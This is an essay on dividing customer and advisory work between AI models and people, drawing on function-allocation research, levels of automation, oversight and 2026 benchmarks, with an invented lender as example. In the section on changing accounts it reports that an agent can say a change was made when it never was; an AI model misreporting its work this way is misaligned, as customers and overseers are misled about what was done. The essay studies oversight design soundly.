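# Dividing customer and advisory work between AI models and people: which parts a model should never perform alone

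## The question, its terms and a running example

Function allocation is the study and practice of deciding which parts of a task people do, which machines do and which they share. Engineers developed it for air traffic control, cockpits and control rooms. The same decision now comes up in ordinary conversations, when an AI model answers a bank's customer, a clinic's patient, a law firm's client or someone applying for a benefit. A model can handle some parts of these conversations alone at little risk, but other parts need a person, whose effectiveness depends largely on what they can see and change.

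The field began with a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which listed what people and machines each do better. Later researchers added levels of automation, a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine acting without telling anyone. Critics objected that giving a machine one function changes the work around it, and proposed treating all the work as joint activity, in which each party's actions depend on the other's.

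### How a conversation differs from a prediction

A credit-scoring model takes a completed application form and returns a single number. The applicant does not react while the model runs, and a reviewer can compare the number with the form. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes oversight of such systems as a check on one output, with correctness as the main goal. The paper contrasts this with the oversight of agents, which are models that take many steps and use software tools. A person overseeing an agent has to follow intermediate actions that arrive faster than anyone can review them.

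Customer and advisory work adds another difficulty because the customer also affects how the task unfolds. She supplies information a piece at a time, partly in answer to the model's questions, and reacts to what she reads. She may also take actions herself, such as making a payment or cancelling a card. Benchmark designers have started to include this in their tests. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a telecom support test set in which both agent and customer can change the state of the service, and another that tests whether the agent stays reliable when the simulated customer is impatient.

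Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, give the most explicit model of the situation. Their test simulates support at a bank, and they treat each task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which is a mathematical description of several actors who each see part of a situation and can each alter it. The state has two components:

$$S = S_{\text{db}} \times S_{\text{history}}$$

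Here $S_{\text{db}}$ is the bank's database and $S_{\text{history}}$ is the conversation so far. The agent cannot see the database directly and must infer its contents from what its tools return and what the customer tells it. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policy and her transaction history mean the agent should cancel it instead. In another script, the customer waits until the agent has frozen all three of her debit cards before mentioning that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

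Omissions are hard to catch when reviewing the work afterwards. If the model never asks whether the customer's income has fallen, the transcript contains no false statement. To a reviewer who sees only the final recommendation, the case looks complete.

Shi and colleagues' model has two players. A real service also has a worker, who takes over difficult cases, approves certain decisions or reads transcripts later, and a firm, which decides what counts as success. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports on five agents in live use at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers. It describes a trade-off between two of the bank's measures, the self-service rate (the share of cases that never reach a person) and a satisfaction score that customers give straight after the conversation. A firm can usually raise satisfaction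 by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to people, but this lowers the self-service rate. The boundary between model and worker therefore depends partly on which measure the firm rewards.

The same choice can enter a model's training. *Everyone is unique* (2026) describes a debt-collection agent trained both to recover more money over the long run and to improve the debtor's experience of the conversation. Those aims will sometimes conflict, and neither the debtor nor the worker decides how to balance them.

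### Functions, performing alone and oversight

A function is a part of a task that someone can assign separately, such as finding out a customer's circumstances or approving a refund. How finely to divide a task is a matter of judgment, and the divisions can change when a model takes on some of the work. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains an economic model by Demirer and colleagues in which a firm does each step of a process by hand, with AI help, or entirely by AI. When several steps that AI can do are adjacent, the firm can chain them and have a person check only the last one. Dropping the other checks saves money, which gives the firm a reason to regroup the work around the chain.

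That saving is harder to justify in a conversation, because the customer reads each message as it comes and may act on it within the minute. In a software project, an intermediate result can stay inside the chain until someone checks the end product.

A model performs a function alone when its output takes effect without a person having judged that particular case. Suppose a manager writes a rule that the model may accept any repayment plan shorter than six months. A model that accepts a customer's plan under this rule performs that function alone, because the manager judged a kind of case and never saw hers. This may be acceptable. For instance, Nubank's card-delivery agent can reissue a lost card without passing the customer to a worker, and a mistake there costs a card and some postage.

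A reserved function is one that a model may assist with but may not perform alone, however skilled it is. This is a much weaker restriction than barring the model from the function entirely. If a firm reserves the refusal of payment plans, the model can still ask a customer about her income, work out what she can afford, point to the policy that seems to apply and draft the letter. But it may not send the refusal before a person has considered it.

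Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does, and they point out that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Meaningful oversight is oversight by a person who has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and who changes it when it is wrong. Nominal oversight is a formality in which the person approves nearly everything, or could not detect or correct an error.

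A worker who must clear sixty draft plans an hour, and who sees a proposed monthly figure above an "approve" button, provides nominal oversight however conscientious she is. If she has the transcript, ten minutes per plan, a telephone and a manager who accepts reversals, her oversight may become meaningful. The definition needs its final clause because a firm can supply all four conditions and still find that its workers approve plans with errors. Only a record of the errors they caught can show whether the oversight is meaningful.

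### An invented lender

The following example is invented. A lender runs a chat channel for customers who have fallen behind on personal loans. A model answers first, and workers are available during office hours. One evening a customer asks whether she can move her payment date from the 1st of the month to the 15th. She pays £220 a month and has missed two payments, so she is £440 in arrears. When the model asks why the date matters, she replies that her employer has cut her hours. A few messages later she mentions that she has been paying a second loan with a credit card.

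The new date she first asked for is no longer the right remedy, because her income has dropped. Spreading the arrears over eight months would add £55 to a payment she already cannot meet. She may need reduced payments for a while, or free debt advice, but the lender will learn this only if somebody asks the right question and takes in the answer.

The conversation breaks into eight functions.

| Function | What it consists of | Possible result of an unchecked mistake |
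|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Confirm that the person typing is the borrower | A relative or housemate learns of the debt |
| Find out circumstances | Ask about income, other debts, health and what has changed | The plan rests on a budget that does not exist |
| Explain the account and options | State the arrears, the charges and the available plans | The customer chooses on the basis of false figures |
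| Notice distress | Pick up signs of hardship or crisis that nobody asked about | A person in crisis receives a payment reminder |
| Recommend an option | Tell this customer which plan suits her | She agrees to payments she cannot keep up |
| Approve or refuse a payment plan | Commit the lender, or turn the customer down | She loses a plan that a person would have granted |
| Change the account | Enter new dates and amounts in the lender's records | The old payment leaves her bank account anyway |
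| Handle a complaint | Record, investigate and answer an objection | The system that made the error also rules on it |

Verifying identity comes first because the law can fix the order of a debt collection conversation. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes the Thai rules, under which a collector who reaches anyone other than the debtor may ask only where to contact the debtor and may not disclose the debt. An agent therefore breaks the law if it makes the right statements in the wrong order.

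Noticing distress is separate from finding out circumstances because it depends on what the customer reveals unintentionally, which a list of questions can miss. Recommending is separate from approving because the customer can ignore a recommendation, but an approval binds the lender. A refusal is an adverse decision, meaning one against the person being served, and it raises questions of appeal that an approval mostly does not.

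Changing the account needs its own row because an agent can report a change that it never made. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) presents a Microsoft test for this problem. The test ignores the agent's report and grades it on the records left in the system, then checks whether the agent can get the same task right twenty times in a row.

Finally, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, has seen more people use AI to write their complaints. It thinks this can help those who are vulnerable or who struggle to put a case in writing.

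### What models can do, and why ability no longer settles the question

Models are now good at much of this. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best text models succeed on about 85% of simulated customer-service tasks, and that the best voice agents improved from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a model that updates customer records by operating the software itself and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Small models can also learn legally prescribed procedures. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues trained one that a firm can run on its own hardware, and tested it on 43 scenarios covering four procedures absent from its training. It passed 15 before training and 40 after.

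Work that depends on a large body of internal policy is harder. The bank in Shi and colleagues' test has about 700 documents, and an average task requires nearly 19 of them and more than nine tool calls. The best model in their March 2026 paper completed 25.5% of tasks. The best score listed on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a later leaderboard for the same test, is 51.3%, so performance has doubled within the year. In the March results, no model completed more than 13.4% of tasks in all four attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would succeed four times in a row in fewer than 1% of cases. The successes must therefore be concentrated in tasks that the models solve repeatedly, while they fail other tasks nearly every time. A lender cannot tell from an overall score which of its functions fall in which group.

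The closest real counterpart to the invented lender is at Nubank, where an agent detects overdue personal loans, simulates instalment plans and guides the customer through them. Gupta and colleagues found that customers rated the new version 40 points higher than the one it replaced. It still scored 23.6 points below the bank's expert human staff, while the bank's other four agents scored within about ten points of the human experts in their areas. We can't tell from these figures why the gap is larger for debt.

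Noticing distress may be part of it. The British Lending Standards Board's *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025) reported on 190 mystery-shopping conversations with ten banks and lenders. Among customers who chatted with a person, 73% felt that the firm had picked up signs of financial difficulty, compared with 57% of those who chatted with a bot. For signs of vulnerability, the figures were 50% and 31%. In one exchange, a customer wrote that she had just lost her job and might struggle to pay, and the bot asked her to try a few key words. Many of those bots worked from fixed menus and templates, so the gap is weak evidence about a model of late 2026. The human figures are perhaps more worrying, since half the customers who reached a person felt that their vulnerability had gone unaddressed.

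As models become more able, the division of work depends more on what they are permitted to do. Gupta and colleagues write that Nubank's agents make no "unconstrained or irrevocable decisions" about credit, debt management or limits, and that the agents work within processes that include human oversight and a way to contest the result. That wording leaves room for decisions that are both constrained and reversible. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues went further and limited their agent to choosing sentences from a catalogue that the creditor has approved, so it cannot make a forbidden statement however the model behaves. It can still choose the wrong approved sentence, and in one representative procedure software could check only 8 of the 35 additional rules.

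The rules are still unsettled. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, expects people who struggle with debt to get suitable support without unnecessary barriers, but this duty concerns results and leaves open how firms divide the work between AI and people. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow, a website on financial regulation, the ombudsman wants the FCA to clarify what records firms must keep, how a customer reaches a human, and how to handle a dispute in which no human took part. The summary also reports very few complaints so far about firms' use of AI. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* describes a survey of 2,000 British adults in which the most requested improvement was easier access to a human, at 39%.

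Model developers have begun to build some restraint into their models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, when working in the company's coding product, proceeds on sensible assumptions if the user does not reply, but waits for input on consequential decisions. The model judges which decisions are consequential, and it waits for the person who gave it the task. At the lender, the person in the chat is a customer in arrears, and her consent to a plan does not show that the lender should have offered it. The lender therefore has to decide beforehand which of the eight functions require the model to wait for a worker.

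## Lists of what people and machines do better

The oldest method for dividing work like the lender's is to ask, for each function, whether a person or a machine does it better. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) gave the answers that later writers call the Fitts list.

### The list and its rule

The Air Navigation Development Board, an American government body, was planning a new air traffic control system. It paid ten psychologists to work out what research it needed on the people who would run the system. They interviewed controllers and reduced the problem to safety and efficiency. Aircraft from many places converge on one runway, so a person or a machine has to order their paths to avoid collisions without leaving the runway idle.

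The psychologists described four possible systems, from most to least automated: fully automatic control, automatic control with a person monitoring it, semi-automatic control with a person performing certain critical functions, and control by people with the help of better displays and computers. To choose among them, the board needed to know what people and machines each did well. The psychologists offered six statements in favour of people and five in favour of machines.

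| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
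| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to a general principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The evidence behind these statements was uneven. For speed, the psychologists cited an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft. For judgement, the psychologists could only describe an experienced controller facing an emergency unlike any he had seen. They admitted that some of their claims were little better than informed opinion, and that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build.

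De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, spell out the rule that follows if one reads the list literally. Designers should automate whatever machines do better and give the remaining functions to people. If $q_P(f)$ is how well a person performs function $f$, and $q_M(f)$ is how well a machine performs it, then

$$f \text{ goes to the machine if } q_M(f) > q_P(f), \text{ and otherwise to the person.}$$

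Dividing work by listing what people and machines each do better assumes that both can be scored on the same scale, that the designer knows all the functions in advance, and that a person's score on one function stays the same when a machine takes over another. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

### The warnings that came with the list

Fitts and colleagues called their comparisons a starting point, and their report contains much of the case against applying the rule literally. They thought people were poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long quiet periods and sometimes fall asleep. They also doubted that a monitor could take over when the equipment failed, because a controller needs to have understood the traffic for some time before an emergency to make sensible decisions during it.

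They therefore wanted people to have active and interesting work, and proposed that machines should monitor people. For example, equipment should prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The invented lender could similarly use software that won't save a repayment plan, whether a worker or a model drew it up, if the payments exceed the customer's spare income. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers to dispute the claim about monitoring, and noted that experiments could settle it.

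The psychologists also foresaw that people would lose skills they rarely used. Pilots who routinely rely on the autopilot or automatic landing equipment may get worse at flying and landing by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later made such effects famous as the "ironies of automation."

The report gives a small example of new equipment changing work unintentionally. Most control centres had arranged their new flight progress boards in a way that hid the controller's work from the assistant. Assistants could no longer help with many parts of the job, and they learned less of it by watching. Fitts and colleagues thought the aviation authority might therefore soon have to open special schools for controllers.

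### The objections

Jordan, whose 1963 paper de Winter and Dodou quote, accepted the facts in such lists but objected to comparing people with machines at all. To say which does a function better, a designer has to describe the function in terms that apply to both, such as speed or error rate. That description is close to a specification for a machine, which engineers can build and improve until it beats the person. Machines therefore eventually do better at every function that anyone can describe. Jordan thought this led designers to "design the man out of the system".

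Fitts saw the same difficulty in 1962. He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and someone could presumably build a device from that model. A function that only people can perform would therefore be one that psychologists do not yet understand.

De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities, such as judgement and induction, that nobody can describe mechanically. This was a reasonable answer in 2011, but it is weak now because language models have gained abilities from the human side of the list. Their developers trained them on huge numbers of examples and scored the results, without writing the description of human judgement that Jordan and Fitts had thought necessary.

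This extends Jordan's argument to any function whose results a firm can score, even if nobody can explain how people do it. The lender can easily score a new payment date because the record is either right or wrong. Noticing distress is much harder to score, since distress that nobody noticed may leave no trace in the data.

Hancock and Scallen objected in 1996 that the list ignores context. They argued that designers never know enough about a situation to describe all its tasks in the list's terms. For example, the lender's customer asked to move a payment date, which looked like a routine account change suited to a machine, but her request turned into a question about whether she could afford the loan. A designer who had assigned "change of payment date" to the machine would have assigned the wrong function. De Winter and Dodou concede that the list leaves out time pressure, learning and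 the organisation around the work, and that it ignores functions that neither people nor machines do well.

Dekker and Woods went further in 2002 and rejected function allocation altogether. They argued that it rests on the substitution myth, the mistaken belief that a machine can replace a person in one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In their view, people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses, because handing a function to a computer creates new ones in people, often unexpectedly.

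An invented example shows how this could hurt the lender. Suppose a worker finds out a customer's true circumstances 80% of the time and, when she does, makes the right decision on the plan 95% of the time. The process then succeeds in $0.80 \times 0.95 = 76\%$ of cases. Now suppose a model asks better questions and finds out the circumstances 90% of the time, but the worker, who decides from its summary without speaking to the customer, is then right only 80% of the time. The process succeeds in $0.90 \times 0.80 = 72\%$ of cases. The result is worse despite the better questioning because the worker's 95% depended on her questioning the customer herself.

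If the lender could test only one of these objections, I would give this one the most weight, because ordinary testing misses the problem. The person and the model can each pass a separate test while their combined work gets worse. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how automated systems can become good team players instead of asking "who does what."

By 1962, Fitts had written that he fell into the trap of trying to make a list, and had called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

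### The defence, and what survives

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory meant to explain and predict which functions get automated. They judge it by six criteria, including simplicity, plausibility and how well it describes real systems. They argue that in aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly collect data and handle routine control while people diagnose, plan and decide, roughly as the list predicts. They also cite a 1997 review that found practitioners still used the list, or variants of it, more than any other allocation technique.

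De Winter and Dodou also criticize the alternatives to the list. Theories about how people and machines complement each other identify many things a designer should consider, but they do not determine whether to automate a given function, and they are difficult to refute. More exact models give definite answers but apply to very few situations. One calculates how long a car should wait between messages to its driver, using the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road, and de Winter and Dodou doubt that it would hold outside a laboratory.

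The complaint about rivals is fair, because the lender has to launch something, and advice to consider the whole system does not settle whether the model may send a refusal letter. The defence of the list itself is weaker than it seems. De Winter and Dodou say that the theory is meant to explain decisions, not to guide engineers, yet they also write that a function "must be automated" if the machine surpasses the human. Even if the theory accurately predicts what firms will do, that gives no particular firm a reason to do it. The prediction does help the lender anticipate pressure from managers to hand over a task once a model outperforms the workers at it.

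Comparing skill is still useful as one piece of evidence among several. It gives the lender a strong reason to keep a function away from a person or model that does it badly, but a weaker reason to assign it to whichever does it best, because the comparison omits the effect on everyone else's work. Practitioners seem to use it roughly this way. HFES, the American professional society for human factors, describes engineering psychologists as predicting whether automation or people would perform each function more reliably and economically. They usually find that people perform their share best with help from machines.

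### A machine that asks the questions

In 2011 de Winter and Dodou could still argue that people kept the larger picture in view because they were better at perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. Medical diagnosis calls for all of these. In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* in which a system called MAI-DxO diagnosed patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The lender finding out a customer's circumstances similarly has to work out what to ask next.

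An earlier version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The researchers turned each of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exchange. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient. It may then ask questions, order specific tests or commit, once, to a diagnosis.

A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the published case never mentioned, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the request was off track. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, on the grounds that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The researchers also calculate the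 cost of each investigation as $300 per visit plus the price of the tests.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely conditions, and another picks tests to distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel debates and then chooses its next step.

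The system got 83% of the journal cases right. According to a Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), the physicians got 22% right without reference material and 36% when they could use textbooks and search the internet. On a set of American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The report also relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams.

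The patients were also simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to real patients, and that Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

For the lender, the Gatekeeper is the more serious limitation. It answers any clear question at once, in clinical language and without holding back. Real patients forget things, misunderstand the question or are embarrassed by the answer. The study therefore measures skill in choosing questions but provides little evidence about getting a reluctant person to answer them. The lender's customer might never have mentioned the credit card if they had been less trusting.

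Other 2026 results support part of the finding. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study in *Science* that used the records of actual emergency patients. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. But HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis and weaker at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Diagnosis may be too broad a task to assign as a whole, since a model can be strong on the final answer and weak on a step that a doctor would want to check.

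### The eight functions in 1951 and 2026

The table applies the literal rule to the lender's functions. The 1951 column describes a hypothetical lender with bookkeeping machines, and the 2026 column is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Function | Better performer in 1951 | Better performer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Person, who recognises a voice or signature | Model, for checking answers against records |
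| Find out circumstances | Person | Model for choosing questions; unsettled for drawing out a reluctant customer |
| Explain the account and options | Machine for the sums, person for the rest | Model, except where the answer depends on a large body of policy |
| Notice distress | Person | Person, on weak evidence |
| Recommend an option | Person | Probably still an expert person |
| Approve or refuse a payment plan | Person | Model, if the lender's policy is explicit |
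| Change the account | Machine for the posting, person for unusual entries | Model, if software checks the records afterwards |
| Handle a complaint | Person | Model for gathering the records and drafting; unsettled for the ruling |

In 1951, people would have kept nearly all customer and advisory work, because conversation draws on judgement, improvisation and long memory. By 2026, their clearest advantages are in noticing distress and advising on debt, but both are uncertain. The evidence on advice comes from Nubank's customer ratings, which cannot show whether the advice was right. In the British mystery-shopting study, the source for the advantage in noticing distress, people often missed vulnerability too. The rule still assigns that task to people because it has no way to record that both people and models do it poorly.

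The entry for approving or refusing a plan is the most troubling. Once the lender has written an explicit affordability policy, applying it is largely deduction, which Fitts and colleagues credited to machines. Taken literally, the list would then let the model refuse customers. It would also let a model rule on complaints about its own mistakes, provided the model was more accurate than a worker. The list doesn't address whether a person should keep such decisions for reasons other than skill.

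The 2026 column will also go out of date quickly. On the journal cases, Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 49.3%, while o3, released about a year later, scored 78.6%. Both beat the generalist physicians, who averaged 20% in that version of the study. The study did not test specialists, who might well have outscored GPT-4o but not o3.

The panel of five doctors mattered less than the choice of model. In one configuration, the panel raised o3's accuracy by only 1.3 points, although it cut the average cost of a case from $7,850 to $2,397. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) likewise reports that the newer results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the panel adds little in emergency cases.

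If the lender divides its work by skill, it will have to revise the list each time it changes the model. That means testing the new model on the lender's own conversations, function by function, and then retesting the workers in the jobs the new division leaves them. A worker who was good at approving plans last year may be out of practice after months of reading summaries.

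## Stages and levels of automation

The Fitts list assigns each function to either a person or a machine, but the lender could also split a function between them. A model could draft a refusal for a worker to rewrite, or send one after an hour unless a worker stops it. Levels of automation distinguish these arrangements by how much of the function the machine does.

### The ten levels

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate undersea vehicles by remote control. The table gives its ten levels in the wording that later writers mostly use, using an invented repayment plan as an example.

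| Level | What the computer does | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The worker devises the plan herself |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | It lists all the plans the policy allows |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | It shows three plans the customer could afford |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes £60 a month for six months |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the plan when the worker clicks "approve" |
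| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It sends the plan after an hour unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the plan and puts a notice in her queue |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the plan, and she can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It sends the plan and flags only the cases it judges unusual |
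| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It sends the plan, and no worker can intervene |

If the worker does nothing, the case waits at level 5, but at level 6 the plan goes out and the model has performed the function alone. A customer service model works at level 9 if it settles most cases itself and chooses which ones to tell a worker about.

### Four stages, each with its own level

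A single level of automation may not suit every part of a task. The lender's model, for example, might be excellent at reading account records but poor at choosing between plans. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a function into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. The designer sets a level of automation for each stage.

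In a hospital, for instance, software can flag an abnormal symptom, combine several symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers a drug. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

Parasuraman and colleagues argued against the substitution myth two years before Dekker and Woods did. Their method for choosing levels of automation begins with how automation would change the person's work. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and asks how it would affect the person's workload, skill, awareness of the situation and tendency to trust the machine too much. If the effects are bad, the designer picks another level.

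Only then does the designer consider how reliable the machine is and what its errors would cost. The expected cost of errors per case is

$$\text{expected cost} = \text{probability of an error} \times \text{cost of that error}$$

Suppose the lender's model enters 2% of payment dates wrongly and each mistake costs £10 to fix. The expected cost is 20p a case. If the model also wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, and each wrongful refusal costs the customer £1,500 in charges and lost options, the expected cost of those refusals is £15 a case, which is 75 times as high despite the lower error rate. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore favoured high automation of information gathering and analysis where the machine is reliable, and much less automation of decisions where a mistake could do serious harm.

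### Levels for recommending and refusing a plan

The table shows one way to apply these criteria to two of the lender's functions. The ten levels describe decisions and actions, so the table uses "high" and "medium" for the earlier stages.

| Stage | Recommending a plan | Refusing a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the model questions the customer and reads her account | Medium: the model does the same, but the worker also speaks to her |
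| Analysing it | High: the model works out what she can afford | Medium: the model does the sums and shows which rules count for and against her |
| Deciding | Level 3: the model shows the worker a few affordable plans | Level 2: the model lists every plan the policy allows, including exceptions a worker may grant |
| Acting | Level 7: the model explains the chosen plan to the customer and tells the worker what it sent | Level 5: the model sends the letter once the worker has approved it |

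For recommendations, the model does a lot of the questioning and arithmetic, but the worker still makes the judgements she needs to practise. Automating the decision further would be premature while Nubank's debt agent still scores well below the bank's expert staff. If a customer writes in the evening, the model can collect the customer's details and explain the available plans that night, and a worker can recommend one in the morning.

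Refusals need more of the worker's time. She speaks to the customer because a worker who decides from a summary may decide worse, as in the earlier invented example. At level 2 she starts from the plans that might still be possible, whereas at level 4 or 5 she would start from a proposed refusal and have to find reasons against it.

The lender could reasonably let the model accept affordable plans at level 7, because the customer gets what she asked for. The model would pass to a worker any request it would otherwise refuse, so the level of automation would depend on the model's decision. This protects customers from automatic refusals, but it also changes the worker's job.

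### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this change in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave her the tasks they don't know how to automate, which can become harder once the easy parts of the job are gone. She also has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

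Suppose 100 customers a day ask the lender for a plan. Eighty simple requests take a worker 5 minutes each and twenty hard ones take 20 minutes each, for a total of 800 minutes. If the model accepts all the simple requests, workers handle 80% fewer cases, but their work falls only by half, to 400 minutes. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the number of cases would leave 160 minutes for the twenty hard requests, or 8 minutes each.

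The workers would also get less practice. Bainbridge noted that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running the plants by hand, which later operators would never acquire. The lender could have the same problem, since its present workers learned to judge repayment plans before the model arrived, but next year's recruits may see only cases the model has already sorted.

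Like Fitts and colleagues, Bainbridge thought that anyone taking over needs time to catch up. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A worker who takes over a chat at its fortieth message also needs time, but the customer is waiting for a reply.

If a computer decides faster than the person supervising it and weighs more factors, she cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. She can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, yet the firm may have installed the computer because it did not trust human judgement on that question. This problem would remain even if reviewers were much better at noticing errors.

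Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also thought that if people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed people can follow, even when this is less efficient. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

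But keeping people involved can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A worker at the lender who does her own sums and then compares them with the model's would be in the same position.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

Bainbridge argued mainly from the nature of the work. Onnasch and colleagues later tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a higher level, a later stage or more automated stages as more automation.

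For each measure, such as performance or workload, the researchers ranked the conditions in an experiment by how automated they were and by how high they scored, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Their measure was Kendall's tau. When no conditions tie, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the higher score, and $D$ is the number in which it had the lower one. A tau of 1 means that every increase in automation raised the score, and −1 means that every increase lowered it. A negative tau is therefore bad for performance and awareness but good for workload, because people felt less burdened.

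| What the experiments measured | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down completely | −0.34 |
| How heavy people felt their workload was | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve people's performance while the automation worked and worsen it when the automation failed. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The figure for routine performance came from sixteen experiments, but the figure for breakdowns came from only nine. Tau also measures how consistently results rise or fall, not by how much. Most of the original experiments did not report effect sizes in a form that the researchers could combine, so the lender cannot use the meta-analysis to estimate how much performance it would lose.

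The loss seemed to grow sharply once the automation chose the action as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation was that people stay aware of a situation by choosing what to do about it. They advised designers to keep people at least partly involved in deciding and acting wherever recovery by hand matters. They also rejected the rule that a medium level of automation is best, because each increase seemed to add some risk.

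This supports asking the lender's worker to choose between plans instead of approving one. However, the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had co-written both. Also, the automation in the experiments stopped, and people knew they had to take over, whereas the lender should more often expect a language model to keep going and give a fluent wrong answer.

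### The dispute over whether levels predict anything

David Kaber, a human factors researcher who had run several of the 18 experiments, reviewed the case for levels in a position paper. He acknowledged that individual experiments gave inconsistent results and that the models' predictions were imprecise, but he still defended levels as useful and the best thing researchers could offer designers. He wanted more experiments in realistic settings and more finely graded levels. He also pointed to the car industry, which had recently adopted a standard set of levels for automated driving.

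Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that a model with poor predictions is not very useful. They noted that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that one of these gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Most of the pattern disappeared when they looked at those four alone. More automation helped airline pilots with routine work, but it had no detectable effect on air traffic controllers on any measure.

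Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. The degree of automation did not affect the operators' routine performance or workload. Operators with more automation were more aware of the situation, which is the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict.

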